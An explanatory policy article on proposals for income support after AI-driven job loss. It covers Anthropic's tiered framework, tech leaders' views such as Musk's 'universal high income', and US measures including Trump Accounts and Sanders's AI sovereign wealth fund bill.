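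Anthropic wants extensions of unemployment benefits to start automatically and work the same way in every state. It does not specify how many weeks they would last or the exact unemployment rate that would start them. Benefits that depend on emergency laws can lapse, as they did for seven weeks from June 2010, when unemployment was 9.4 percent and senators were arguing about the cost.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that an October 2026 bill from Senate Democrats would let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Since benefits are generally half the old wage, the 52-year-old could then collect about $30,000 instead of $15,000. The national rate has been 8.5 percent or higher in only four downturns since 1948.

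Anthropic responds to the objection that longer benefits slow the return to work by citing studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic. These studies found that extended benefits did little to reduce job searches and helped families keep up essential spending. Anthropic also cites research which found that households cut their spending sharply when benefits run out.

Basic needs relief is meant for that moment. It would be a monthly payment to displaced workers whose unemployment insurance has ended, and to people entering the labour market who can show that they have searched for work for some time without success. People who took jobs in understaffed fields such as nursing, teaching or childcare could get more. This comes close to a guaranteed income, except that new entrants must prove they have looked for a job. The payment would reach graduates, whom unemployment insurance usually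 excludes because they have no recent earnings. Anthropic does not propose an amount. Monroe (2026) agrees in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require more than unemployment insurance.

### Rules to slow the replacement of workers

At the second tier, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that control how fast firms displace workers, if job losses exceed what the economy can absorb. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that governments should steer a disruptive technology when they have no good way to compensate the people it harms.

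Anthropic insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses business to those that don't. Suppose one of two competing insurers replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its premiums. If the other keeps its staff, it loses customers and may have to dismiss those staff a year later anyway. A rule that bound both would let them replace staff gradually. But an American rule would not bind a foreign competitor, and the framework does not cover that case. Amodei comes closest to an answer in his essay, where he suggests that democracies coordinate their economic support because employment crises can spread across borders.

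The Windfall Trust's newsletter describes this as conditional support for slowing AI development. Anthropic's narrower wording covers the rollout of AI and the displacement of workers, and does not mention limits on building more capable models, which is Anthropic's business. Slower adoption would still reduce the company's sales.

Anthropic has not said what a rule on the pace of automation would look like. It could be a limit on layoffs, a notice period or a tax on rapid cuts, but a firm could get around any of these by not replacing people who leave. Regulators would also need to know which job losses AI had caused. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and restricting automation in a recession like that would not address the cause. Anthropic notes in its study of the labour market that causes are easier to establish when effects are large and sudden, as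 they were at the start of the pandemic. Gradual losses, which a rule on pace would tend to produce, would be harder to trace.

### Above historical peaks: candidates without a recommendation

Anthropic gives no unemployment rate for the third tier. Gizmodo presumes that it means more than 25 percent, the rate in 1933. The highest monthly rate since the modern series began in 1948 is 14.8 percent, in April 2020. If Gizmodo is right, even the top of Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10 to 20 percent would not bring the country to the tier that includes basic income.

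Some third-tier support would build on existing programmes. Anthropic would consider extending unemployment insurance automatically as conditions worsen, and opening basic needs relief to people with too few hours of work. Over the months, benefits would move towards a common floor instead of following each person's old wage, since it is hard to justify paying people according to a former salary for years. With a floor of $15,000 a year, the size of the UBI in Dynan and colleagues' example, the 52-year-old's weekly payment would fall from $577 to $288, while that of someone who used to earn $20,000 would rise from $192 to $288. Turning the benefit into a UBI would then mostly mean dropping the remaining conditions and paying people with jobs as well. Paying people with jobs would be by far the more expensive step.

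For anything beyond this, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It lists UBI, public wealth funds that invest in AI, part-ownership of AI companies for workers and much larger capital accounts as ways to distribute money. Possible funding sources include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. Anthropic notes that paying everyone is simple but imprecise, while payments tied to displacement reach the right people but are harder to run. Amodei goes a little further in the essay, where he says long-term income support will probably be necessary if there is a large, permanent fall in demand for labour.

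Anthropic proposes that the government borrow to pay for its response to a sudden slump, as governments usually do. If AI raised output while keeping people out of work permanently, the country would need new taxes instead, because the present system collects less from capital than from wages. If inflation or a debt crisis ruled out new spending, Anthropic proposes changing regulations, making private insurance compulsory and moving money from other parts of the budget. It does not explain how these measures could replace the incomes of tens of millions of people. It also proposes spending part of any AI surplus on staff for schools, hospitals and care homes, partly to keep paid work available for people who want it.

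Anthropic expects to phase out some early measures if conditions approach the third tier, because those measures tie income more closely to employment. It promises to flag them but never names one. In the third tier it would enlarge wage insurance, with higher caps and longer payments, even though wage insurance reaches people only through a job and so seems an obvious measure to phase out. Enlarging it could make sense while some jobs remain, but the company doesn't say how to decide when to stop.

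### Is the unemployment rate the right trigger?

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it, the government measures it regularly and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. Anthropic adds that if growth and unemployment speed up together, high unemployment is "the single strongest signal" that much of society is missing out on the gains. It also wants governments to watch the share of adults in the labour force, the number of people who work fewer hours than they want, wages, and the share of national income that goes to workers.

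The official unemployment rate usually leaves out jobless Americans who haven't looked for work in the past four weeks. In the harsher scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the rate would rise by 2 percentage points, from 4.3 percent to 6.3 percent, which is not far above Anthropic's first tier. But about 11 million people, 4 percent of adults, would have left the labour force, and counting them as unemployed would put the rate above 12 percent. Dynan and colleagues consider a UBI in this scenario, but the official rate, which is Anthropic's main trigger, would still be far below the second tier.

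Windfall Trust makes the same criticism in general terms, calling the unemployment rate a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected. Many of them would drop out of the workforce, never enter it or settle for too few hours. The newsletter prefers hiring and labour force participation as measures. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job might work better, because it reflects everyone without a job, whether or not they are looking, and leaves out most students and pensioners. Anthropic lists participation among its secondary signals, and its basic needs relief would reach some people outside the official count. But Anthropic doesn't say how far participation would have to fall to move the country from one tier to the next.

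Anthropic acknowledges that pay can fall while people keep their jobs. A 52-year-old who accepts $40,000 in place of $60,000 counts as employed. The framework's first page refers to economic models in which output doubles and wages collapse. If workers in such an economy took whatever pay they could get, unemployment might stay low. The framework's remedy, wage insurance, would not help someone whose employer cuts their pay, or a graduate whose first salary is half what it would have been.

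Another weakness is the time it takes to pass laws. Amodei complains that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act, and Anthropic wants the government to design its responses before it needs them. Yet extended unemployment insurance is the only payment in the framework that would start automatically. Basic needs relief, the limits on displacement and every third-tier candidate would each need a vote in Congress, probably during a slump.

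## What do Elon Musk, Google DeepMind and other technology leaders say?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, wants the federal government to send people cheques large enough to live well on. His proposal is far more generous than Anthropic's but far less detailed, and he has never said how large the cheques would be. Economists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have graded a long list of policies without promising any of them. Other technology billionaires would cut income tax for ordinary earners, and some company heads see no need for new payments because they expect AI to create new jobs.

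### Musk's "universal high income"

Musk has predicted some form of universal income for ten years, and the income he describes has become more generous over time. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) traces several of these statements.

| Date | Occasion | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | CNBC interview | "A pretty good chance" that automation leads to a universal basic income |
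| November 2023 | British AI safety summit | The income will be high, not basic |
| December 2025 | Post on X | Nobody will be poor in future, so nobody needs to save |
| 17 April 2026 | Post on X | Federal cheques are the best answer to unemployment caused by AI |
| July 2026 | Interview with *The Economist* | Money will not matter in 2036 |
| 29 September 2026 | White House | An "age of abundance" is the likeliest result |
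| 6 December 2026 | *The Tim Pool Show* | "Universal epic income" in five to ten years |

Musk's 2025 remark was about private gifts to children's investment accounts, which Anthropic wants to extend to adults. BIEN, the basic income association, repeated the remark in a July 2026 round-up, alongside Musk's forecast that work will become optional within 20 years.

The April post comes closest to a policy because Musk specified who would pay and what for. He called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" and predicted that the payments would not cause inflation. Widerquist calls this prediction possible but naive in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026).

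Musk's reason is that robots and AI would make nearly everything so plentiful that costs fall and everyone can afford a good life, as Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* summarises the argument. He often points out that the richest person in the world cannot buy a better phone than anyone else. Phones suit the argument because most of the expense is in designing them and building the factories, so each extra copy is cheap. Flats near the centre of a large city are different because robots cannot make more land there. Altman's 2021 plan assumed that AI would raise land prices.

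Musk also expects the robots to give everyone better medical care than he gets now. When he said so at the White House, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Musk replied that jobs have always changed. The reporter had a point, because many Americans get health insurance through an employer. Plentiful care also doesn't guarantee that everyone can get it. Americans spend almost twice as much per person on healthcare as people in comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million of them were uninsured all of last year.

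Tesla only began early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in October 2026. Musk told investors that the company aims to make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or roughly a million a year. That would be one robot a year for every 330 Americans. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, five years of production at that rate would match about an eighth of the American labour force. Rival manufacturers and AI software would add to this, but the "epic income" Musk describes, with trips to Mars for anyone who wants one, would take far more.

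Tim Pool, the podcast's host, asked Musk where the average person would get the money to buy from him. Musk answered that people could rent the machines. He said an Uber driver with no capital could run 20 self-driving cars and earn 20 times as much, as long as the cars brought in more than the rent. This might work for the first driver, but if a city's 1,000 drivers each rented 20 cars, passengers would have to spend 20 times as much on rides for every driver to get the promised income. More likely, 50 drivers would run the 1,000 cars the city needs, and the other 950 would be looking for work. The owner of the cars could also raise the rent until little profit remained, or run the fleet itself.

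### Who would get the cheques, and when?

Musk has not set an amount, and his April post is unclear about who would qualify. The Washington Times took it as a call for payments to Americans displaced by AI, while *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats it as a bigger version of a cheque for everybody. If "high" meant the $60,000 that the 52-year-old used to earn, the cost would depend almost entirely on who qualified. Paying that to the 3 million displaced workers in Dynan and colleagues' milder scenario would cost $180 billion a year. Paying it to 260 million adults would cost $15.6 trillion, about twice total federal spending now.

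Musk also does not say when the first cheque would go out, though he expects epic income to arrive in five to ten years. If money stops mattering in 2036, people will need cheques in the years before, when AI has taken some jobs but has not yet made housing and food nearly free. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) had already objected in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* that workers do not want to wait for robots before getting financial relief.

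Musk has not named a source of revenue either. He told Pool that low birth rates and the cost of benefits for the elderly would bankrupt the United States even if the government ended all waste and fraud. On his account, then, the government that is supposed to send the cheques will go bankrupt unless the machines generate enough money to prevent it. To collect that money, the state would have to tax the machines' output or their owners, who include Musk.

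Private gifts could not fill the gap. In October 2026, MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* reported on a proposal for Musk to give out SpaceX shares and called it a step towards "universal basic capital", which means giving people assets instead of payments. But if Musk had $1 trillion and split all of it equally among Americans, each would get a one-time gift of about $2,900.

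### Hassabis and the DeepMind Institute

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, has said much less about payments. In an August 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, he predicted great prosperity from AI but called its fair distribution more of a political question. He has since remarked on social media that pension funds or sovereign wealth funds could spread ownership of the gains, according to a secondhand account on the summary site gentic.news. A pension fund pays its members, most of whom have worked for years, so a graduate who never finds a first job would get little from it, but a sovereign wealth fund, also called a public wealth fund, can pay every citizen.

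Economists at his laboratory, Google DeepMind, have gone into more detail. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption that advanced AI might cause. Julian Jacobs is a research scientist at the laboratory, and Alex Imas is its director of AGI economics. Their essay, dated July 2026, is on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

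The essay presents the views of Jacobs and Imas, not Google's. Hassabis is one of the DeepMind Institute's three directors, but the institute calls its pieces "conversation starters" and warns readers not to take them as Google's official view. The directors expect contributors to disagree, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The essay is a published proposal that does not bind the institute or anyone else.

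Jacobs and Imas judge the policies on four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility, and durability across different scenarios. Separate criteria are useful because a policy can do well on one and badly on another. For the 52-year-old, cash does much better on welfare, since $15,000 a year pays some rent, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI yields a dividend of only $5. Cash is also easier to deliver. In 2020 the federal government began sending pandemic payments to households within three weeks of the law's passage, whereas a wealth fund needs years to acquire its assets.

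Owning capital could give people more agency than receiving cash payments. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed literate workers living close together in cities, who could organise strikes. One suggestion for replacing that leverage once robots do all the work is to give everyone a share of the capital and "kill switches" that would let people shut some of it down. Citizens could then withhold the machines as strikers withhold their labour, which cash payments would not let them do.

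Google DeepMind has also published a research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, that favours cash payments. Several software agents assessed 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in scenarios ranging from a mild shock to an economy with almost no human work. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy, one that should work reasonably well whichever scenario occurs. The main measure is a negative income tax, the kind of payment Nixon proposed in 1969, supported by targeted industrial policy. This kind of automated assessment can compare the arguments for each measure, but it cannot show how families would respond to the payments.

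A negative income tax suits uncertainty because its payments adjust to people's incomes. Suppose the government guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, so the payment ends at $30,000. The 52-year-old gets nothing while earning $60,000. Without a job, the worker gets $15,000, and with a part-time job that pays $16,000, a top-up of $7,000. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss. Payments rise automatically if more people lose work or settle for very low pay, including people whom the unemployment rate misses. That would solve much of the problem with Anthropic's main trigger.

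It has weaknesses too. A worker whose pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 gets nothing, while wage insurance would pay $10,000 a year. If the government counts income by calendar year, someone who earned $30,000 by the end of June and was then laid off would get no payment until January. Recipients also lose half of each extra dollar they earn, before other taxes, which gives them less reason to take a badly paid job.

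Imas does not base the case for redistribution on the fear that firms will run out of customers. In June 2026 he and Trammell argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a collapse in demand is unlikely. The usual reasoning is that income workers lose goes to owners, who spend or invest it, so somebody still buys what the machines produce. If that is right, companies could prosper while displaced workers could not pay the rent, and the companies' need for customers would be a weak guarantee that they will back income support.

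### Tax cuts from Khosla and Bezos

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, would start with tax reform. In March 2026 he proposed taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages and using the money to exempt everyone who earns less than $100,000 from federal income tax (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). He thinks AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030 and expects such a reform before 2040. Khosla also supports a national wealth fund, but he opposes a proposed one-time 5 percent tax on California's billionaires, which he compares to a junkie's fix.

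The exemption would help people with jobs. A single worker earning $60,000 pays about $5,000 in federal income tax and would save all of it. After a layoff, the same worker might have only $15,000 of unemployment benefits, which is too little for a single person to owe the tax, so the exemption would save them nothing.

Khosla argues that his plan would raise enough money because people who earn more than $10 million a year pay 40 percent of all capital gains tax. That share doesn't show how much a higher rate would bring in. In 2022 taxpayers with incomes below about $100,000 paid some $270 billion in federal income tax, so the plan would have to raise roughly that much every year. Investors can put off capital gains tax by not selling, and their heirs never owe tax on gains that built up before the owner died. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania,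 estimated in 2021 that taxing the gains of people with incomes above $1 million at 39.6 percent would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years. If heirs had to pay as well, it would raise $113 billion. Khosla's plan would tax more people, but it would have to raise more than 20 times that $113 billion over ten years to break even.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, proposed a smaller exemption on CNBC in May 2026. The bottom half of earners would pay no federal income tax, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. That half already paid only about 3 percent of all federal income tax in 2022, or roughly $820 per return. Bezos argued that doubling his own taxes would not help "that teacher in Queens". His exemption might not help the teacher either, because New York's public schools start full-time teachers at more than $65,000, and the bottom half of tax returns in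 2022 covered incomes only up to about $50,000.

He is right that doubling his income tax would raise little. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2021, from leaked tax records, that he paid $973 million in federal income tax between 2014 and 2018, while his wealth grew by $99 billion. Doubling the tax would have raised about 60 cents more per American per year. The sum is small because income tax does not apply to gains in the value of shares until the owner sells them. Taxing gains like wages, as Khosla wants, would not change that rule.

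In January 2026, Dario Amodei openly appealed to other billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Many in the industry are unconvinced. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed Donald Trump in 2024 after President Biden proposed taxing gains on unsold assets.

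### The case that new work will appear

Andreessen also rejects the premise that AI will leave people without work. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that machines let firms produce more with the same staff, so prices fall. Customers then spend what they save on other things, including new products, and firms hire people to make them. He wrote that assuming there is only so much work to go round is an old mistake, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. The historical record largely supports him, as the failed prediction of the "Triple Revolution" memorandum showed.

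Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar case using radiology as an example. He distinguishes a job's tasks, such as reading scans, from its purpose, which for a radiologist is diagnosing disease. If AI reads scans faster, a hospital can treat more patients and may need more radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but nearly a decade later radiologists were still in short supply. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that higher productivity leads to job losses only if the world runs out of ideas. He sells the chips that AI runs on and Musk sells robots, so both have a commercial reason to offer optimistic forecasts.

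Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made a similar distinction about office work. In a February 2025 interview, he accepted that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, but said people should not confuse the work with the worker. He said workers would move on to new tasks, as office staff did when email and spreadsheets arrived.

This argument can fail, as the telephone operators' case shows. Americans made far more calls after the switches became automatic, but machines connected them, so the extra demand did not bring back the operators' jobs. Radiologists have kept their jobs because the software does only part of the work. New work will go to people only if they can still do some of it better or more cheaply than a machine, and the new industries that Andreessen expects could be automated from the start. He argued in his essay that prices would then fall so far that everyone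 would be rich. This is close to Musk's forecast, and it also leaves out how people would support themselves until prices fell.

At a conference in Shanghai in August 2019, Jack Ma, then chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told Musk that he was not worried about jobs. He expected AI to shorten the working week to about 12 hours. People would then need more than three times their hourly pay to earn as much as in a 40-hour week. Musk replied that AI would make jobs pointless. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, was more pessimistic than Ma. He told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could take over most remaining human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies would need to help protect society.

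### Objections to paying people without work

Some leaders oppose a UBI itself. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that it would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He thinks people need to be useful and proud of what they do. The manifesto gives no evidence that cash has this effect, and the objection applies less to people who have looked for a job and can't get one.

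Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has moved from interest in basic income to hostility. In 2017 he told Harvard graduates that society should explore it so that everyone has "a cushion to try new ideas", according to *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). That summer he praised Alaska's oil dividend. In July 2025 he criticised others in the industry for wanting to automate all valuable work, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give each person an AI to pursue their own goals. This resembles Altman's universal basic compute, and it has the same drawback as Musk's fleet of rented cars, because a tool doesn't give anyone an advantage in finding customers if everyone has it.

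Rajan writes that it would be hard to find a technology chief executive who dislikes UBI, but Zuckerberg's letter shows that he has turned against the idea of living on payments. Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, gave $3 million to city cash programmes in 2020, enough to pay 500 people $500 a month for a year.

Kai-Fu Lee, who now heads the Chinese AI company 01.AI, accepts that AI will take many jobs but considers UBI a painkiller for the people AI hurts. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* he proposed a government stipend for people who care for others, do community service or study. The 52-year-old could qualify by looking after an elderly parent. The government would pay for work that families and neighbours mostly do for free, and for care that people may still want from a human when machines can do most other things. Officials would have to decide what counts as care and check that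 people were providing it. Anyone too ill to do any of the three activities would need another benefit.

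## What has the United States government proposed?

President Donald Trump's administration at first dismissed the idea of paying people in place of work, but a year later Trump was talking about giving every American a share in the AI companies. Congress has created investment accounts for children, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Democrats have proposed bills that would tax AI companies to pay for jobs, retraining and dividends, but none had become law by early December 2026.

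### From refusal to partnership

In June 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the idea of a future in which people stop working and live on government benefits. He attributed the idea to the left and wrote on X, "This is their fantasy; it's not going to happen." At a conference in Washington the same month he said he did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment", according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a…* He argued that AI would automate the routine parts of jobs and let workers get more done. He said farming had shrunk in the same way without causing mass long-term unemployment.

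Sacks told the audience that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better, not to AI itself. But if one claims handler with AI can do the work of three, the other two still need an income. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to use existing funds to retrain workers displaced by AI, but it created no new payment for them.

Trump had already shown an interest in public ownership. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund. Its stated aims were to lighten taxes on families and small businesses and to provide economic security, and it did not cite AI, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The government later acquired stakes in makers of steel, rare earths and computer chips.

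Trump brought AI companies into the plan on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters about a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He said Americans would benefit from AI's success and so would "like it better". Later in June he said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Neither reason is about replacing lost wages. A dividend that goes to everyone does not depend on anyone being out of work, so Trump could back it without conceding that Sacks had been wrong about unemployment.

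Sacks, who had left his post by then, opposed government ownership. He blamed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for frightening the public with predictions of huge job losses, which they had since softened. He joked that he could almost support Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the companies as a "stupidity tax".

### What is known about the talks with OpenAI

Trump said on the record that he had spoken to all the AI companies and expected to meet them soon. Altman has argued publicly that the public should own part of the industry. Almost everything else about the talks comes from press reports.

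On 4 June the news site NOTUS, citing unnamed sources, reported that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with AI executives, including Altman, about their companies voluntarily handing over shares. The returns would serve public purposes, such as a dividend for every household. The sources said Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. If so, he was promoting a public stake to the White House months before Sacks ruled out payments in place of work.

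On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) linked the offer to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and whether Americans would gain from the industry's enormous valuations. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. The reports left unclear whether the shares would carry votes, which agency would hold them and whether OpenAI's rivals would join in. Neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December. A gift of this size would pay each American only a few dollars a year, so its main value to OpenAI would probably be political.

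### The children's accounts

The federal government has created one new form of capital ownership since 2025, an account for children called a "Trump Account". The tax law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 set up the accounts, which opened for deposits a year later.

- **Who can have one:** any child under 18 with a Social Security number.
- **The seed deposit:** $1,000 from the Treasury, but only for US citizens born from 2025 to 2028. A parent or guardian has to apply for it.
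- **Other deposits:** family and friends can add up to $5,000 a year in total. An employer can contribute up to $2,500 of that.
- **Investments:** low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American shares.
- **Withdrawals:** none until the year the child turns 18. After that the account follows the rules for an ordinary retirement account, so withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually carry a 10 percent penalty. Exceptions include college costs and up to $10,000 towards a first home.

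A child born in 2025 can first withdraw money in 2043. At 5 percent a year above inflation, the $1,000 would by then be worth about $2,400, or two weeks of the 52-year-old's previous pay. If the family also put in $5,000 every year, the account would hold about $140,000. Every eligible child gets the same federal deposit, but the size of the account will depend mostly on how much the parents can save. Children born before 2025 get no federal deposit. In December 2025 the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, pledged $250 each to 25 million children, mostly ones who don't get the federal money.

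Supporters of the accounts, such as Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted children to own part of the American economy and learn how investments compound. AI was not a stated reason for the accounts. Others made that connection, including Anthropic, which wants to extend the accounts to adults. The index funds already give children a small stake in listed companies that sell chips or AI services.

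### Sanders's plan to take half

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. A company paying in new shares would have to double its share count to give the public half, which would halve each existing owner's stake.

The bill reaches well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), in Fortune, names as the targets. Leddy explains that it covers any business with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or AI services. AI services include developing and selling models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold the commerce secretary would adjust each year.

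Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's size at $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at the $850 billion valuation reported in June, would supply only about 6 percent of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from giants such as Google and Nvidia.

Companies with other businesses besides AI would have to split in two within 90 days, so that the public got half of only the AI business. The two companies could not share directors, and the AI company could not own, lend to or belong to the other. The telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. A split would also separate an AI laboratory from the business that funds it, as search advertising does at Google, so the shares in the fund might be worth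 much less than the estimate based on today's prices. A company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a penalty of $1 million, which is tiny compared with a stake worth hundreds of billions.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block company decisions that would hurt Americans, including ones that would cause widespread job losses. In principle, the commission could protect the 52-year-old's job, but only by influencing what AI companies sell. It would not control an insurer that used their software to replace its claims staff.

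Sanders expects the fund to start by paying everyone about $1,000 a year. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value annually, but the fund could never sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms do not yet make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Even established American companies typically pay dividends of 1 or 2 percent of their value a year. The commission could use its votes to press for bigger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to invest. Sanders says the companies would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall would mean smaller dividends for households.

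He argues on moral grounds that AI was built from humanity's shared knowledge and from what tens of millions of people have created, so the public should own part of what it earns. He compares the fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that those governments financed their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. That makes the comparison weak, though Sanders could answer that AI companies don't own the books, websites and research used for training either. That answer supports some payment, but it is not a reason to set the share at half, or to give all of it to Americans when much of the material came from other countries.

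### Legal obstacles

When Trump raised the idea of a public stake, Stan reported that the legal mechanism for it was unclear. The stake in the chipmaker Intel is a poor model. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion that Congress had already provided for chip manufacturing. Congress has set aside no comparable sum for companies that build AI models, so the companies would have to donate their shares, or Congress would have to buy or tax them.

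Under a general law on gifts to reduce the national debt, the Treasury can accept donated shares only if it sells them and puts the proceeds towards the debt. Some departments have separate powers to accept gifts for their own work, which might allow the government to hold a stake. Paying dividends to households would still require Congress's approval, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without it. DeHaven makes a similar point about Trump's 2025 order, arguing that no president can create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

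Sanders avoids these problems by going through Congress, but the Constitution limits how Congress can tax. It must divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on property, among the states by population. This would be nearly impossible for a tax on companies clustered in California and Washington state. The rule does not apply to an excise, which is a tax on an activity. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, therefore proposes "an excise tax on systemically important AI activity", according to the official description on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 4825* (2026). Courts would have to decide whether a tax that takes half of a company's shares falls on the activity or on the company. Shareholders could also argue that the government was seizing property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits. Neither question has a close precedent.

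### Owning what the government regulates

DeHaven's broader objection, which applies to Trump's plan as much as to Sanders's, is that the government cannot neutrally buy from, tax, investigate, sue, prosecute or subsidise AI companies while it owns part of them. Suppose regulators are deciding whether to delay a new OpenAI model for safety tests, and the delay would cut the company's value by a fifth. If the company were worth $850 billion, a 5 percent government stake would lose $8.5 billion. A $7 trillion fund would lose $1.4 trillion if shares across the industry fell as much.

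The government already has this conflict of interest, because it collects 21 percent of most companies' taxable profits and so gains more when a profitable company prospers than it would from a 5 percent stake. But the tax applies to every company. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of its competitors, it would have a reason to favour OpenAI in contracts and investigations. Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent, which would reduce this problem but still leave smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

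Another remedy is to separate the owner from the regulator. Norway owns two-thirds of its oil company, Equinor, but one ministry manages the shares and another oversees oil production. The United States could also hold shares without voting them, as it mostly agreed to do at Intel. Giving up the votes would ease Sacks's fear that a government with control over AI would use it to censor and monitor people, but it would do little about the financial conflict of interest.

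Sanders rejects a passive stake because influence over the companies is one of his main aims. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, and that the people now making these decisions are not accountable to the public. He sees government power to overrule AI companies as a way to correct a conflict of interest, since their directors currently answer to investors. His reply is weakest on the commission's independence, because a president would nominate every member and the Trump administration has dismissed members of several supposedly independent agencies. Sacks's warning is stronger if a president could fill the commission with allies.

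Other critics worry about competition. The Center Square, a news service, quoted analysts who predicted that the Sanders tax would handicap American companies and drive AI work abroad. One called the idea "nutty". The bill has rules against moving offshore to escape the tax, but they would not stop investors from putting new money into foreign companies that do not have to give up shares.

### Taxes for jobs, training and wages

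Several Democrats would tax AI companies in cash instead and spend the money mainly on people who lose work. Some of their proposals are bills, and others are still plans.

| Sponsor | What the money would provide | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders (S. 4825) | Dividends for everyone, plus housing, health care and education | Large AI companies, once, in shares | Introduced 18 June 2026 and sent to the Senate Finance Committee |
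| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs (H.R. 10044) | Public jobs | Large AI companies, every year | Introduced 7 August 2026 and sent to two House committees |
| Senator Mark Kelly | A trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities | Companies that benefit most from AI | Introduced September 2026 |
| Senator Brian Schatz | Retraining with a living stipend and health benefits | AI companies, on their revenue | Planned in February 2026 |
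| Senator Ron Wyden | A wage-security programme for workers who lose jobs to AI | Technology companies and data centres | Proposal |
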